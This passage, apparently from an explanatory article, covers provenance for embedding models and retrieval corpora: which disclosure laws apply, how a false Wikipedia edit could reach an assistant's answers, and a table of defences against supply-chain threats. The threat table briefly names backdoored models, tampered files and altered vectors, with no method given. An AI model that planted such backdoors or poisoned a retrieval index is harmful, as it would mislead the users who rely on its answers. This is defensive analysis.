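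The agencies' advice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission released in July 2025. The summary lists large public datasets and the most heavily used websites. The template doesn't require hashes or revision numbers, so a reader could learn that a company used Wikipedia but not which version.

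Embedding models will usually fall outside this duty. The Commission's guidelines generally cover models that can generate text, speech, images or video and that took more than 10²³ calculations to train, and an embedding model generates only vectors. Training all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also took far less computation than that. Even if every text in its 102.4 million training pairs had 128 tokens, the common estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, some 1/28,000 of the threshold, excluding the training of its base model.

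Two other laws set related requirements. California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since January 2026. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which is due to apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers of software products to list at least the main components in a bill of materials.

| Guidance or law | Embedding models | Retrieval corpora |
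|---|---|---|
| AI data security guidance, May 2025 | Doesn't name them, though its advice on other people's models would fit | Doesn't name them, though it covers data used to operate AI |
| EU training summary | Usually outside | Outside, unless a developer also trains a covered model on the text |
| California's training-data law | Outside if they only produce vectors | Outside if systems only search them |
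| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Doesn't name model weights as a component | Doesn't name them |

A company could therefore comply with all three laws and still keep no record of which Wikipedia revision its assistant quotes.

### One sentence from edit to answer

Suppose that in April 2026 an editor changes a small bridge's opening date in a Wikipedia article from 1931 to 1913, and nobody notices. Wikimedia includes the article in its structured dataset in May, and a company builds an assistant from that dataset.

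| Stage | What somebody can check today | What the record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Wikipedia's history gives the old and new text, the time and the account | The editor's signature, and any confirmation of the date |
| Export | The revision number identifies the exact version | A hash of the cleaned text that matches the one for Wikipedia's source text |
| Hub dataset | The company can pin the commit and hash the files | A signed build record that links the export to these files |
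| Passage | The company can compare the passage with the revision | The revision number, if the program that splits the article drops it |
| Vector | The company can embed the passage again and compare the results | Any link to the text or model within the vector itself |
| Answer | The app can show the passage and link to its revision | Proof that the language model used the passage correctly |

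Cleaning creates the first gap in the chain. Removing Wikipedia's formatting changes the bytes, so the hash of the cleaned article can't match the hash of the original revision. To check the article against the revision, a developer has to clean the revision again with the same software or compare the words.

The company can prevent the loss at the passage stage by copying the revision number into every passage. Each number takes 8 bytes, so this would add about 0.7 gigabytes to a collection like RAPIDS's, whose 88 million vectors take up 251 gigabytes. Wikipedia keeps a permanent address for each revision, so the company's app, unlike Ente's app, could then link to the exact revision it used.

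If the company had instead used wikimedia/wikipedia, it could have traced the text only as far back as the hub, because that dataset has no revision numbers. The company's developers could still have pinned and hashed the files.

In this example, the assistant gives the wrong date even if every check succeeds, because a valid signature on a dataset doesn't make its sentences true. But the revision number makes the error easier to correct later. If an editor restores 1931 in June, a program that compares the company's revisions with Wikipedia's current ones can find the changed article, and the company can replace the passage.

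The last table applies only if developers carry out each check and reject files that fail. For the hash column, they must also have recorded the hashes of a version they had tested.

| Threat | Pinned commit and recorded hash | Signature from the expected publisher | Public log | Build record that others can repeat | Wikipedia revision number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief replaces a tested file | Stops it | Stops it if the thief can't sign as the publisher | Exposes a false signature if somebody is watching | Helps if the new file has no valid record | Helps with altered Wikipedia text |
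| A stranger takes over an abandoned name | Stops it | Stops it | Little help | Little help | Helps with altered Wikipedia text |
| A hub sends one user a different file | Stops it | Stops it unless the file is an older signed version | Stops it if the log has one hash per version | Helps | Helps with altered Wikipedia text |
| Somebody tampers with a model while converting it | No help if the first version was bad | Shows only who signed the copy | No help | Exposes it | No help |
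| A publisher hides a backdoor in its own model | No help | No help | No help | Helps only if somebody can repeat the training | No help |
| A re-uploader edits a copy of Wikipedia | No help if the first version was bad | Shows only who signed the copy | No help | Exposes it | Exposes it by comparison |
| A bad edit enters a snapshot before editors revert it | No help | No help | No help | No help | Lets a developer find the later revert |
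| Somebody alters vectors in an index | Exposes it if the operator hashed the index | Exposes it if the operator signed the vectors | Little help | Exposes it by recomputing them | No help |
| A false sentence stays on Wikipedia unnoticed | No help | No help | No help | No help | Shows who added it, once somebody doubts it |
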